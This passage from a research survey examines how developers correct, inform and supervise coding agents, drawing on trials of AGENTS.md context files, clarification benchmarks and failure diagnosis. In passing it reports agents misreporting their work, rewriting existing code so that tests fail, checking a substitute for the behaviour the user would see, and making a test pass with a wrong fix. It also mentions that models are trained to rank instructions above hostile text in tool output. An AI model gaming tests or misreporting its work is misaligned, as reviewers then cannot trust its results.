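Tang and colleagues could tell how a breakdown ended in only 9.3% of cases (1,504), partly because people rarely write back to say that a fix worked. In 91.5% of those cases the agent fixed the problem after the developer's correction, in 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% (about 45 cases) the agent corrected itself.

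The researchers looked only for breakdowns that the developer objected to. If an agent breaks a test, then notices and repairs it before replying, the developer has nothing to object to and the mistake is not counted. The 91.5% is therefore partly a result of how the researchers defined a breakdown, and these figures do not show that agents rarely catch their own mistakes.

Agents did better with execution errors, such as a command written for the wrong operating system. Tang and colleagues report that agents corrected 20.2% of these themselves. This can't be a share of all the roughly 463 execution errors, because that would mean about 94 self-corrections, twice as many as in the whole dataset. It is presumably a share of the small group of execution errors that were visibly resolved, and 19 out of 94 such errors would give this percentage. The 3% is a share of resolved breakdowns of every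 kind, not only execution errors.

The numbers are small, but one would expect a difference because the computer returns an error message as soon as a command fails, while an agent that has misread a request gets no such signal until the developer replies. This supports Zhong and Zhu's emphasis on feedback that the agent can use.

But agents did not reliably carry the lesson into the next session. When two consecutive sessions in a repository both contained breakdowns, an execution error in the second was about four times as likely as usual if the first had one. One agent, for example, joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, does not accept. It recovered once the developer passed on the error message. A note in the repository might keep the next agent from making the same mistake.

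### How often agents ask

People would have less to correct if agents asked before guessing, but studies differ on whether agents ask more often than people interrupt them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude Code asked in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while people interrupted more often, in 3.5% to 5.2%.

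The two teams probably counted different events. Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted uses of a Claude Code tool that shows the user a question with a set of possible answers. After the user answers, the agent continues the same turn. If the agent instead types a question at the end of an ordinary reply, the turn ends and no tool use is recorded. Anthropic had Claude read completed turns and work out why each one stopped, so its count would include typed questions.

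The mix of tasks may also affect how often agents ask questions. Agents in SWE-chat asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested.

Anthropic also uses a broad idea of clarification, as its most common reasons for stops show:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
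| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
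| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A tool might remove some of these stops. For example, when Claude asks a person for test results, a tool could let it run the tests itself. People still have to decide whether to grant approval or access, and they still have to make some of the choices between approaches.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Among those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted a pause for ambiguity, compared with 40% of the others.

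An agent that asks questions more often doesn't always succeed more often. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which used simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions and completed 3% of them successfully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions and completed 11% successfully. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.2's extra questions lowered its success rate.

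Agents also have trouble knowing which questions to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) tested whether they could identify the points in a request where the user's answer would change what the program does. It measured this with an F1 score, which is high only if an agent raises most of the necessary questions and few unnecessary ones. With the same 27-billion-parameter model, Claude Code scored 9.6%, OpenHands 10.6%, and a method designed for the task 19.9%. Stronger models may do better, but even 19.9% is far too low for a developer to rely on the agent to notice what she forgot to specify.

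### Matching the records to the eight jobs

These researchers' categories mostly describe what the agent did wrong, and one mistake can call for several kinds of help. None of the researchers sorted their data by the jobs that people do for agents.

| What people do | Closest categories in the records | Why the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| State the goal | Misread requests; Claude's stops to clarify | The developer may have been clear, or may not have decided yet |
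| Point to context | Interruptions to give context or corrections | One category combines missing facts with wrong approaches |
| Choose tools | Malformed commands; requests for access | Neither requires the person to pick a better tool |
| Interpret failures | Wrong diagnoses; reports that something failed | A user can paste an error message without explaining it |
| Enforce design rules | Broken rules | Any stated rule counts, including how the agent should communicate |
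| Approve risky actions | Claude's stops for approval | A click on a permission prompt is not a message, so counts of pushback miss it |
| Check the result | Faulty code; misreported work | A check that finds no problem may leave no trace |
| Clean up | Unrequested changes; deleted agent code | People also delete code when they reject a whole approach |

Broken rules are the largest category that Tang and colleagues found, and they do not fit easily into Zhong and Zhu's scheme. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of broken rules to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. When a developer has to repeat such an instruction, her help looks avoidable because the answer already existed, but the agent already had that answer. Giving the agent another document to read may therefore achieve little. A program that blocks the forbidden change could work better if the rule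 is precise enough to check automatically.

A small case study suggests that people may help coding agents more by asking questions than by supplying information. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) analyses 162 messages that a person sent to coding agents while trying to speed up a kernel, a small, performance-critical piece of code. Of these messages, 36% were instructions, 27% questions, 19% approvals, 12% corrections and 7% goals. Every large gain in speed followed a question that either made the agent look at a different part of the system or challenged its claim to have reached a limit. None followed a message that supplied missing information. The agent could already make the necessary measurements but had not been prompted to.

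This was a single project whose goal was to improve a number, so other work may need more facts from the person. Still, the person mainly kept the agent from settling too early, which is not on the list of eight jobs. In their messages, the agents claimed 126 times that there was a limit or that something was impossible. A script that ran whenever the agent tried to finish did part of the person's work by sending it back 59 times. But the script could only make the agent continue, and the large gains came after someone asked the agent a good question.

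## Identifying context: trials of repository instruction files

Before an agent can change a program sensibly, someone has to know which files, conventions and past decisions matter to the task. In the shop example, the developer knew which of two functions sets the live shipping fee, that pages must get prices from the pricing module, and whether an order still ships free after a coupon. An agent could find the right function by reading the code. It could also see that existing pages use the pricing module, but not that they have to. It could not find the coupon policy by reading if nobody had written it down.

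Developers have two main substitutes for a person who knows these things. They can put the information in a context file that the agent receives in every session, or let the agent search the repository for it.

### How files and search results reach the model

Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into the conversation before the user's first request, with a statement that the model must follow it exactly. Codex does the same with AGENTS.md, but without that statement. The model sees the project's code only after the agent opens a file, and the file's contents arrive as tool output. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that hostile text in a web page or file cannot take over the agent. When an instruction file conflicts with the code, the model therefore tends to follow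 the instruction file, even if the file is wrong.

An agent that does its own searching spends tokens only on what it reads, but it can miss relevant code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes systems that narrow a repository in stages, where later steps can't reach any file left out of the first selection. A coding agent in a loop can search again, but it will do so only if something indicates that its first choice was wrong. The shop's agent opened the function for old invoices, which looked like a plausible place to fix a shipping fee.

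Claude Code also offers an intermediate form called a skill, a folder with a short description and longer instructions. *Cortex* (2026) explains that rules load automatically, whereas the agent has to choose to open a skill.

Context files are now common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories on 16 October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median project with such a file gave its agents 818 words. On average, about half the statements were rules, 30% were descriptions, and the rest were references such as commands and pointers.

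### The ETH Zurich trial

In February 2026, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents complete tasks. Most of the team worked at ETH Zurich. They used two sets of Python tasks:

- SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from 11 popular repositories, none of which had a context file. Here the researchers compared no file with one that the agent's own model had written, using the command that its maker recommends.
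- CTXBENCH, which the team built, has 138 tasks from 12 less known repositories whose developers had written context files. Here they compared no file, a model-written file and the developers' file.

Each agent attempted each task once, and succeeded if its code passed all the hidden tests.

| Agent and model | Lite: no file | Lite: model's file | CTXBENCH: no file | CTXBENCH: model's file | CTXBENCH: developers' file |
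|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Compared with no file, model-written files lowered the average slightly on both sets, and developers' files raised it by 2.4 points, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Agents did 4.2 points better with developers' files than with model-written ones. This difference was statistically significant, but would not be after a strict correction for the four comparisons made.

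The effect on cost was much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. The agents took more steps, ran more tests and read more files.

The agents did so partly because they followed the instructions. When a context file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They used a repository's own tools 2.5 times per task if the file named them, and almost never otherwise. So the files did not raise success rates even though agents acted on them.

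### Why overviews did not help

Many context files begin with an overview of the repository, meant to help the agent find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps each agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed, and found that overviews did not meaningfully reduce that number. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with a context file because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context.

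The most likely explanation is that overviews mostly repeat what the agent can find anyway. To test this, the researchers deleted all other documentation and example code from the CTXBENCH repositories and reran three of the agents. Without that material, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. Overviews may therefore help in projects with almost no documentation, which might explain why some developers are convinced they work.

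*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) reports a similar result for mature company repositories. On 28 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 58.5 without extra knowledge, 57.8 with a list of relevant locations, 57.0 with general engineering documents, and 59.2 with knowledge selected for the task. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each score, which is about five points. If finding the right place had been the main obstacle, the list should have helped more.

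### Later and conflicting trials

In July 2026, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two newer agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Codex was tested on 17 real changes from three Python repositories, and Claude on 15 of them. Each agent made three attempts per task in each of three conditions: no context file, the full AGENTS.md from the start, or a set of wiki pages it could open at any point. Claude passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its attempts respectively, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%.

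The trial had so few tasks that it could easily have missed a useful gain. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point effect, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

The individual failures are more informative. Khatri examined four near misses and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not facts about the repository. In one, the agent had to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but its code retried after a failure instead. This may be poor design, or the request may not have made clear which behaviour the developers wanted. Either way, the project's context file didn't help. Codex failed this task every time, and Claude passed it twice in three attempts without the file and once with it.

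The AGENTS.md file for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, and this practical fact did change how Claude worked. Claude ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with it and 1.7 times with the wiki page, and its average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The shop's developer gave the same kind of help when she told the agent to run only the checkout tests. Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards, in a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

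An earlier trial also found savings. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell by 28.6%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median number of tokens the model wrote fell by 16.6%. The median total number of tokens, including those the model read, hardly changed. The researchers inspected 50 results to check that the agent had made a real attempt, but did not test whether the code was correct, so some of the faster runs may have produced worse code.

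These savings are hard to reconcile with the higher costs in the ETH Zurich trial, which also included Codex with a GPT-5.2 model. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, and only context files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose. Such files may save more exploration on small tasks, but the two teams also used different repositories, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

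Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks that it solved on some attempts and failed on others. It solved 50.0% without rules and 57% to 64% with rules, depending on which of seven sets it was given. Rules picked at random from other projects worked as well as carefully chosen ones, and the researchers suggest that simply having rules makes the model more careful. But in their next experiment, Claude solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules, ten points more than before, so variation between experiments could account for most of the gain.

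They also removed 18 rules one at a time. Removing three of them hurt performance, and all three were prohibitions. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" had the largest effect, 20 points on 35 tasks. An agent could plausibly need that reminder, but with 18 rules tested, one large difference could arise by chance.

The clearest gain came from a small model with limited context. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) limited Qwen3.5-35B to a context of about 16,000 tokens. The model invented ten bug fixes for a repository, attempted them, judged its attempts and added advice to a guidance file, over three to five rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 25.5% of tasks without guidance, 28.3% with the initial guidance and 33.0% with the refined version. It produced a gradable fix more often, but the share of those fixes that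 were correct stayed at about 59%. This fits the finding in the harness experiments that support matters more when context is scarce, since a strong model with ample context has less need for guidance on where to look.

### Rules that agents cannot learn from the code

All these success rates depend on tests, which usually cannot detect whether an agent followed a project's conventions. For example, a page that reads a price directly from the database may still show the correct price, even if the project's conventions forbid direct reads. A context file could therefore save a reviewer a good deal of work without changing the success rate.

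In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether agents follow a repository's conventions. They gave two Claude Code agents and two Codex agents small tasks with two correct solutions, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text, and recorded which one each agent chose. Without relevant examples in the repository, all four agents preferred the same solution in each of six cases. When all the existing code used the other solution, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. So agents pick up a consistent convention from the code, and a context file that restates it adds little.

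Whether agents copy a convention depends on where it appears in the code. An agent adding a feature for tasks adopted a convention in 96% of runs when the three existing task files used it, but in only 4% when the three equivalent files for projects used it and the task files did not. A team that has introduced a better practice in one part of its code cannot expect agents to spread it to the rest.

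Here a written rule makes a large difference. The researchers made all the existing code follow one convention and asked for the other:

| Guidance in the request | Runs that used the new convention and passed the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A rule that takes precedence over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| The rule and the example | 60 of 60 |

In four open-source repositories, putting such a rule in the context file raised the number from 0 to 117 of 120. This supports Gloaguen and colleagues' recommendation that developers limit context files to requirements agents cannot find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

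But these were short tasks with one precise rule. In the recorded sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, the most common breakdown was an agent violating a rule. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites experiments in which agents followed instructions less reliably as interactions grew longer. A context file is a good way to tell an agent about an unusual rule, but it gives little assurance that the agent will still follow the rule hours later.

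### When the file is out of date

Agents usually follow a written rule over the convention in the code, even if the rule is obsolete. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the context file prescribed one convention and the code consistently used another, as happens when a team changes its practice and forgets to update the file. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

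Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all projects. With this sentence, they told agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, Codex stopped rewriting old code, and all the tests passed.

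The sentence works well for an outdated file, but it could undo a rule that a team has just introduced and not yet applied to its code. Zhu and colleagues tested that second case, in which the file was right and the code was old. An agent often can't tell from the text alone whether the file or the code is out of date. A date and a reason beside each rule would help, but Zarzycki found that 74.0% of instructions give no reason. Upkeep also varies. Developers had edited 82% of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's popular repositories at least once, whereas Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 74% of such files had never changed.

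### When only the user knows

Neither a context file nor a search can supply a requirement that exists only in the user's head. A side experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which a model rewrote the task descriptions in SWE-bench Lite to be more precise, gives an idea of how much such information can matter. Without any context file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8% and the small Qwen model's from 30.3% to 46.9%. These gains were far larger than those from context files in the same trial. The model that rewrote the descriptions was instructed not to reveal the solution, but it was given the accepted fix, so it had information about the developers' chosen behaviour that an agent starting work would lack.

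An agent that lacks this knowledge can ask. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, a second model that has the full requirements. When it has finished asking, it builds the software without further help. For two models, the researchers also measured success with no questions and with the full requirements from the start:

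| Coding model | No questions | With questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for one model and 52% for the other. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, completed 67% of the tasks with questions. Agents also misunderstood some answers and, depending on the model, later misstated 3% to 6% of the requirements the client had fully explained.

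The low scores overstate how much an agent that asks no questions would get wrong in practice. The acceptance tests require the program to start in a particular way and use particular input and output formats, so an agent that guesses these details wrong can fail even if a client would have accepted its software after a small change.

In another respect, the test is too easy. The instructions tell the agent to clarify important details, and the client always has an answer, whereas real clients may not have made up their minds. In the original Upwork conversations, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest emerged later, and an agent that asks all its questions at the start would already have been building by then.

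Noticing that something is missing is a separate skill. Ambig-SWE, a benchmark by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, leaves information out of GitHub issues and lets the agent question a simulated author. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes or obscures three to five important facts per task, and the agent gets an answer only if its question is directly about one of them. It uses software tasks that top models solve about 85% of the time within three attempts when they have all the facts, so that a failure is more likely to come from the missing information. *ClarEval* (2026) also penalises redundant questions, since an agent could otherwise score well by asking about everything.

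Agents seemed weak at noticing missing context in the CONTRA experiment, though they ran on a fairly small model. The large gains in SWE-Clar came from agents that had been told to ask, so they don't justify expecting the same from an agent that has to notice the gap itself.

### What to write down, search for and ask

Agents can usually find where code is, what it currently does and which conventions neighbouring files share. Copying this information into a context file can leave developers with an outdated copy, and they gain little from it unless the model is small or the project is badly documented.

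A context file is better for lasting facts that the code doesn't show or shows misleadingly. Examples are a slow test suite, a new convention that replaces an old one, and the shop's ban on reading prices from the database. Details that matter only to some tasks can go in separate documents or skills. OpenAI did this in one project, using a short AGENTS.md as a map to longer documents. This approach keeps the file small, but the agent may never open the document it needs.

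Requirements that nobody has written down or decided have to come from a person. The hardest to notice are those the code already seems to settle. If the shop's program calculates shipping before it subtracts a coupon, a €55 order ships free whether the coupon reduces it to €50 or €45. An agent reading that code would find a clear rule and see no reason to ask about it, even if nobody deliberately chose to calculate shipping first.

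## Interpreting feedback: experiments with test results and simulated users

A context file can include a warning that the test database sometimes stops, but someone still has to work out whether that caused a particular test to fail. A failed test shows only that the software's output differed from the expected output. The software or the expected output could be wrong, or the fault could lie somewhere else.

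### One failed test and four possible repairs

Suppose the shop's developer writes a test for the coupon case that nobody had covered. It puts €55 of goods in a basket, applies a €10 coupon and expects free shipping. The test fails with the message "expected 0.00, got 4.90". At least four things could have gone wrong:

| What is wrong | How it caused the failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The code | The shop applies the €50 limit before coupons, but the function subtracts the coupon first | Change the function |
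| The test | The shop applies the limit after coupons, and the developer entered the wrong expected fee | Change the expected fee to €4.90 |
| The environment | A colleague left the limit at €60 in the test database | Restore the test data and leave the code and test alone |
| The understanding of the request | The shop has no policy, so the developer assumed one rule and the agent assumed the other | Ask whoever sets the policy, then make the code and test match it |

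The message is the same in every row, so the agent needs other evidence, such as the shop's written policy or the data in the test database. Rerunning the test after a repair doesn't show whether the repair was correct. If the expected fee is wrong, the agent can still make the test pass by changing the function, and the shop will then give away shipping it meant to charge for. Zhong and Zhu's H3 procedure put diagnosis before editing for a similar reason.

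Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, sorted failures in much the same way while building their benchmark. Separate AI agents wrote the tests and the reference solutions, and neither could see the other's work. When a solution failed a test, reviewers identified the cause before anyone made changes. A faulty test led to changes in the tests only, a faulty solution led to a new solution, and an ambiguous requirement led to a new specification. If the environment was at fault, they repaired it and ran everything again.

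Even widely used tests can be wrong. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that the tests for many of the remaining tasks rejected correct solutions or required behaviour not mentioned in the task (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, *SWE-Together*, 2026).

### Explaining a failure

Early research on self-repair tested whether a model could explain its own errors. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (released in 2023, published in 2024), Olausson and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and CodeLlama solve short programming problems. When a program failed its tests, a model explained the error, and the explanation guided a repair. Replacing GPT-4's explanations with an experienced programmer's raised the number of repaired programs by 58%. Explanations from a stronger model also helped weaker ones. The researchers concluded that the models' main weakness was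 explaining why code was wrong.

Those models are now old, and the problems were easy to diagnose in one respect, because the tests and the environment were assumed to be sound. In a large system, the reason for a failure may be hard to find in the logs, because an integration test runs several parts of the system together and each part writes its own log. At Google, the median failing test had 16 log files with 2,801 lines in total.

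*LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads these logs. It merges them chronologically and has Gemini 2.5 Flash search them for the cause of the failure. It then posts a short diagnosis, with links to the relevant log lines, on the change's code review page. Three experienced engineers judged its diagnoses of 71 failures and found 64 (90%) successful. In the other seven, a crash had kept the system from saving a log that the tool needed.

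The engineers counted a diagnosis as successful if its conclusion or any of the log lines it highlighted gave accurate context for the cause, but did not measure whether it led to a correct repair. The failed diagnoses lacked evidence that a better model could not have supplied. In one project, OpenAI's engineers addressed the same need for evidence by giving agents access to logs and the running application. Google's tool has since run on 52,635 different tests. Developers, who still choose the repair themselves, marked it "Not helpful" in 5.8% of cases.

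Flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on another with the same code, are harder to diagnose. An agent that mistakes a flaky failure for a bug may rewrite code that works. Researchers had trained small language models to recognise flaky tests from the test's code alone and reported nearly perfect scores. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) traced these scores to a shortcut in the data, where the "reliable" tests were repaired versions of flaky ones. When they substituted tests that had stayed reliable over many runs and tested the models on projects absent from the training data, the models did no better than a program that always gives the same answer.

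Gültekin and colleagues also collected 86 flaky tests that exercise a whole application. The test code and the log together revealed a cause for 42% of them. Diagnosing the other 58% required more evidence about what happened during the run, so an agent that only reads code and logs could not do it reliably, however good its model. A coding agent can also rerun the test, which is the usual remedy, but reruns can miss rare failures. One earlier team ran each test 10,000 times and still missed some flaky ones.

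Agents may write flaky tests more often than people do. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic check flagged agent-written tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as human-written ones, partly because agents used random values and files more often. But the check only looks for suspicious patterns in the code, and the previous study shows that these can be a poor guide to flakiness.

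When a build fails, meaning that the source code does not become a working program, it produces a log. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) describes a loop for moving software to a different type of processor. After each failed attempt, the model receives the newest log and a list of its earlier repairs, but not the old logs, which could distract it with outdated errors. Reading the log does not guarantee a working repair. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026) gave models 567 real failures from continuous integration and found that many more patches could be applied to the code than made the whole run pass.

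### Accurate reports and incomplete repairs

Feng and colleagues tested what agents do with an accurate report of a failure. They ran 12 models in Claude Code on 61 tasks from 34 repositories. Each model attempted each task under three protocols, for a total of 2,196 runs. A run succeeded if the final software met every requirement and everything that had worked before still worked.

| Protocol | What the agent receives | Success |
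|---|---|---|
| Full | All the requirements at the start, for one session | 40.3% |
| Progressive | Requirements in stages, with one response to each | 51.6% |
| Progressive with corrections | The same stages, plus up to two reports of failures per stage | 64.1% |

A fixed model, Hy4-Preview, wrote the reports. After each response, the researchers' software ran hidden checks on the agent's work. The researchers had already matched each check with a description of the problem a user would see. Hy4-Preview chose at most two of these descriptions and turned them into an ordinary message. In a task based on the drawing program Excalidraw, for example, it could report that a connecting line stayed in place when the user dragged a shape. The message did not name the failed check or the faulty code.

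These reports rarely led to a complete repair. Of the 733 stages that failed after the agent's first response, agents repaired 95 after one report and another 18 after a second, for a total of 15.4%. This figure somewhat understates the agents' ability, because each stage includes all earlier requirements, so one persistent fault can count several times. Nine TypeScript tasks accounted for 354 of the failed stages, and agents repaired only 14 of those. In the remaining tasks, they repaired 99 of 379, or 26%.

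However, the rise in final success from 51.6% to 64.1% overstates the effect of the reports. In 119 cases, a model failed a task without corrections but succeeded in a separate run that allowed them. In 57 of these cases, the successful run received no corrections, so ordinary variation between runs must explain the difference.

These results differ sharply from the recorded sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. There, agents fixed most breakdowns after a correction, counting only the few whose outcome was known. Real developers can also explain a cause or keep correcting after two attempts. Hy4-Preview described only symptoms, whereas the programmers in the self-repair study explained why the code was wrong. Feng and colleagues didn't test such explanations, so their results don't show how much an explanation would have helped.

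In 75% of the 263 runs that failed even with corrections, the agent either did not check the behaviour the user would see or checked a substitute. One agent repaired an internal routine and confirmed that it worked, but the live service still used the old behaviour. The report the agent received was accurate, but its own test wrongly indicated that the problem was fixed.

Some repairs did not last. Grok 4.6 repaired 25% of its failed stages, the highest rate, but of the requirements it had met that later stages rechecked, 28% were no longer met. GPT-6 Astra repaired only 12% of its failed stages, but all 57 of its rechecked requirements were still met, and it had the highest final success rate, 72.1%. A person supervising Grok would therefore have to recheck old features after each correction, as the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews did.

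### What the simulated user knows

Hy4-Preview could write accurate reports because someone had already written hidden checks and described what each failure would look like. The experiment measures the value of good feedback but does not show that a tool could produce such feedback without those checks. Other benchmarks use a language model to play the developer, and the same caution applies, to varying degrees.

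In *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), the agent begins with a short, incomplete request based on a GitHub issue and has to get the rest from the simulated user. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user imitates a busy senior developer who starts with a vague request and then corrects the agent one point at a time. *SWE-Together* recreates 109 tasks from real recorded sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat.

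| Benchmark | What the simulated user knows | What it sees of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| King and Flanigan | The full issue, but not the solution or tests | Only the agent's messages |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | The complete instructions, including exact names and formats, but not the hidden tests | The agent's files and changes, though it cannot run tests |
| Wu, Zhao and colleagues | The real user's goals and follow-up messages, and what prompted them | A summary of each turn and the changes made |

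The simulated user in *Dialogue-SWEBench* most resembles an ordinary person reporting a bug. It cannot run code, and a second pass over its replies removes any claim that it has run some. The agent must diagnose the fault itself, but it can ask what the user saw. Across four models, the ordinary OpenHands agent solved an average of 32.9% of the tasks. When instructed to list the details it needed and ask for any that were missing, it solved 46.9%.

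The simulated developer in *SWE-INTERACT* has much more information. It can compare the code with a complete specification and tell the agent, for example, that a function has the wrong name. A tool could do the same for a real team only if someone had first written such a specification. Even with this feedback, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 50.7% with full instructions at the start to 26.7% in conversation, and GPT-5.5's fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

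Feng and colleagues found the opposite, that agents did better when requirements arrived in stages. The style of the requests may explain much of the conflict. The messages in their study stated each new requirement clearly, whereas the simulated developer in *SWE-INTERACT* is designed to withhold details until the agent has built something. Forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each made up about a third of the failure labels in *SWE-INTERACT*. Another 12% marked a requirement that the simulated developer had never mentioned. In one case, the hidden tests called a function without a list of allowed websites, but nobody had told the agent that the list should be optional.

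Which model plays the developer may also affect an agent's score. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the developer and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. The difference is only six of 75 tasks and could be due to chance, but GPT-5.5 also inspected the agent's work more than four times as often as Opus 4.7 did. A change in an agent's score may therefore partly reflect how carefully the simulated developer reviewed its work.

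In *SWE-Together*, the simulated user has the benefit of hindsight, because its instructions come from a session that has already ended. It stays silent by default and speaks when the agent's progress matches a situation in which the real user spoke. Stronger agents needed fewer corrections. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its runs with a correction score of 1.38 per task, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% with a score of 2.17. (The score counts a clear correction as 1 and a hint as 0.2.)

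Four people who compared simulated and real users side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But even convincing messages may not suit a new agent, because it might make a mistake that the original agent did not, and the recording would contain no reaction to it. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) therefore generates new replies from the user's goals and criteria instead of keeping to the recorded messages. A model still has to infer those goals from what the person happened to say.

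### "This is not what I meant"

A program can read an error message, a failed test or a build log. It can also check software against a written requirement, if the requirement is precise enough. A developer who says "this is not what I meant" may be reporting a failure that a program could detect, or adding a requirement that nobody had stated.

Feng and colleagues distinguished corrections, in which users report that the software fails a stated requirement, from requests that add or clarify one. Of the 147 groups of requirements that users introduced after the first request, 85 depended on information that the agent could not have had earlier. Agents had already built the required behaviour in only 1 of 956 checks made before the user asked for it. After the user asked, they built it correctly on the first attempt in 77% of cases. For these requirements, the person mainly supplied a decision,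 which better failure diagnosis would not have replaced.

Benchmarks capture such decisions poorly because they need outcomes that a program or a model can grade. Wu, Zhao and colleagues kept only about 1% of their 11,260 recorded sessions, favouring those with clear goals and observable results. They acknowledge that their benchmark has limited coverage of open-ended tasks and qualitative judgements. Their simulated user also cannot see the screen. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) distinguishes software that meets a stated objective from software that a particular user will accept, because users differ in expertise and in what they expect when an agent hands over its work.

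Some of these judgements, such as a decision that the €50 limit applies before coupons, can become tests. But if the basket page shows the correct fee in grey text that customers overlook, a test of the fee will still pass. Someone has to look at the page and decide that the text is too faint before anyone can write a check for it.

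## Enforcing architectural boundaries: OpenAI's million-line repository

The shop's agent made the basket page read the shipping fee directly from the database. The page showed the correct fee, but the developer rejected the edit because the shop's pages must get prices from the pricing module. A program could have caught this without her. A file normally has to name the other files it uses, so a forbidden dependency is visible in the code.

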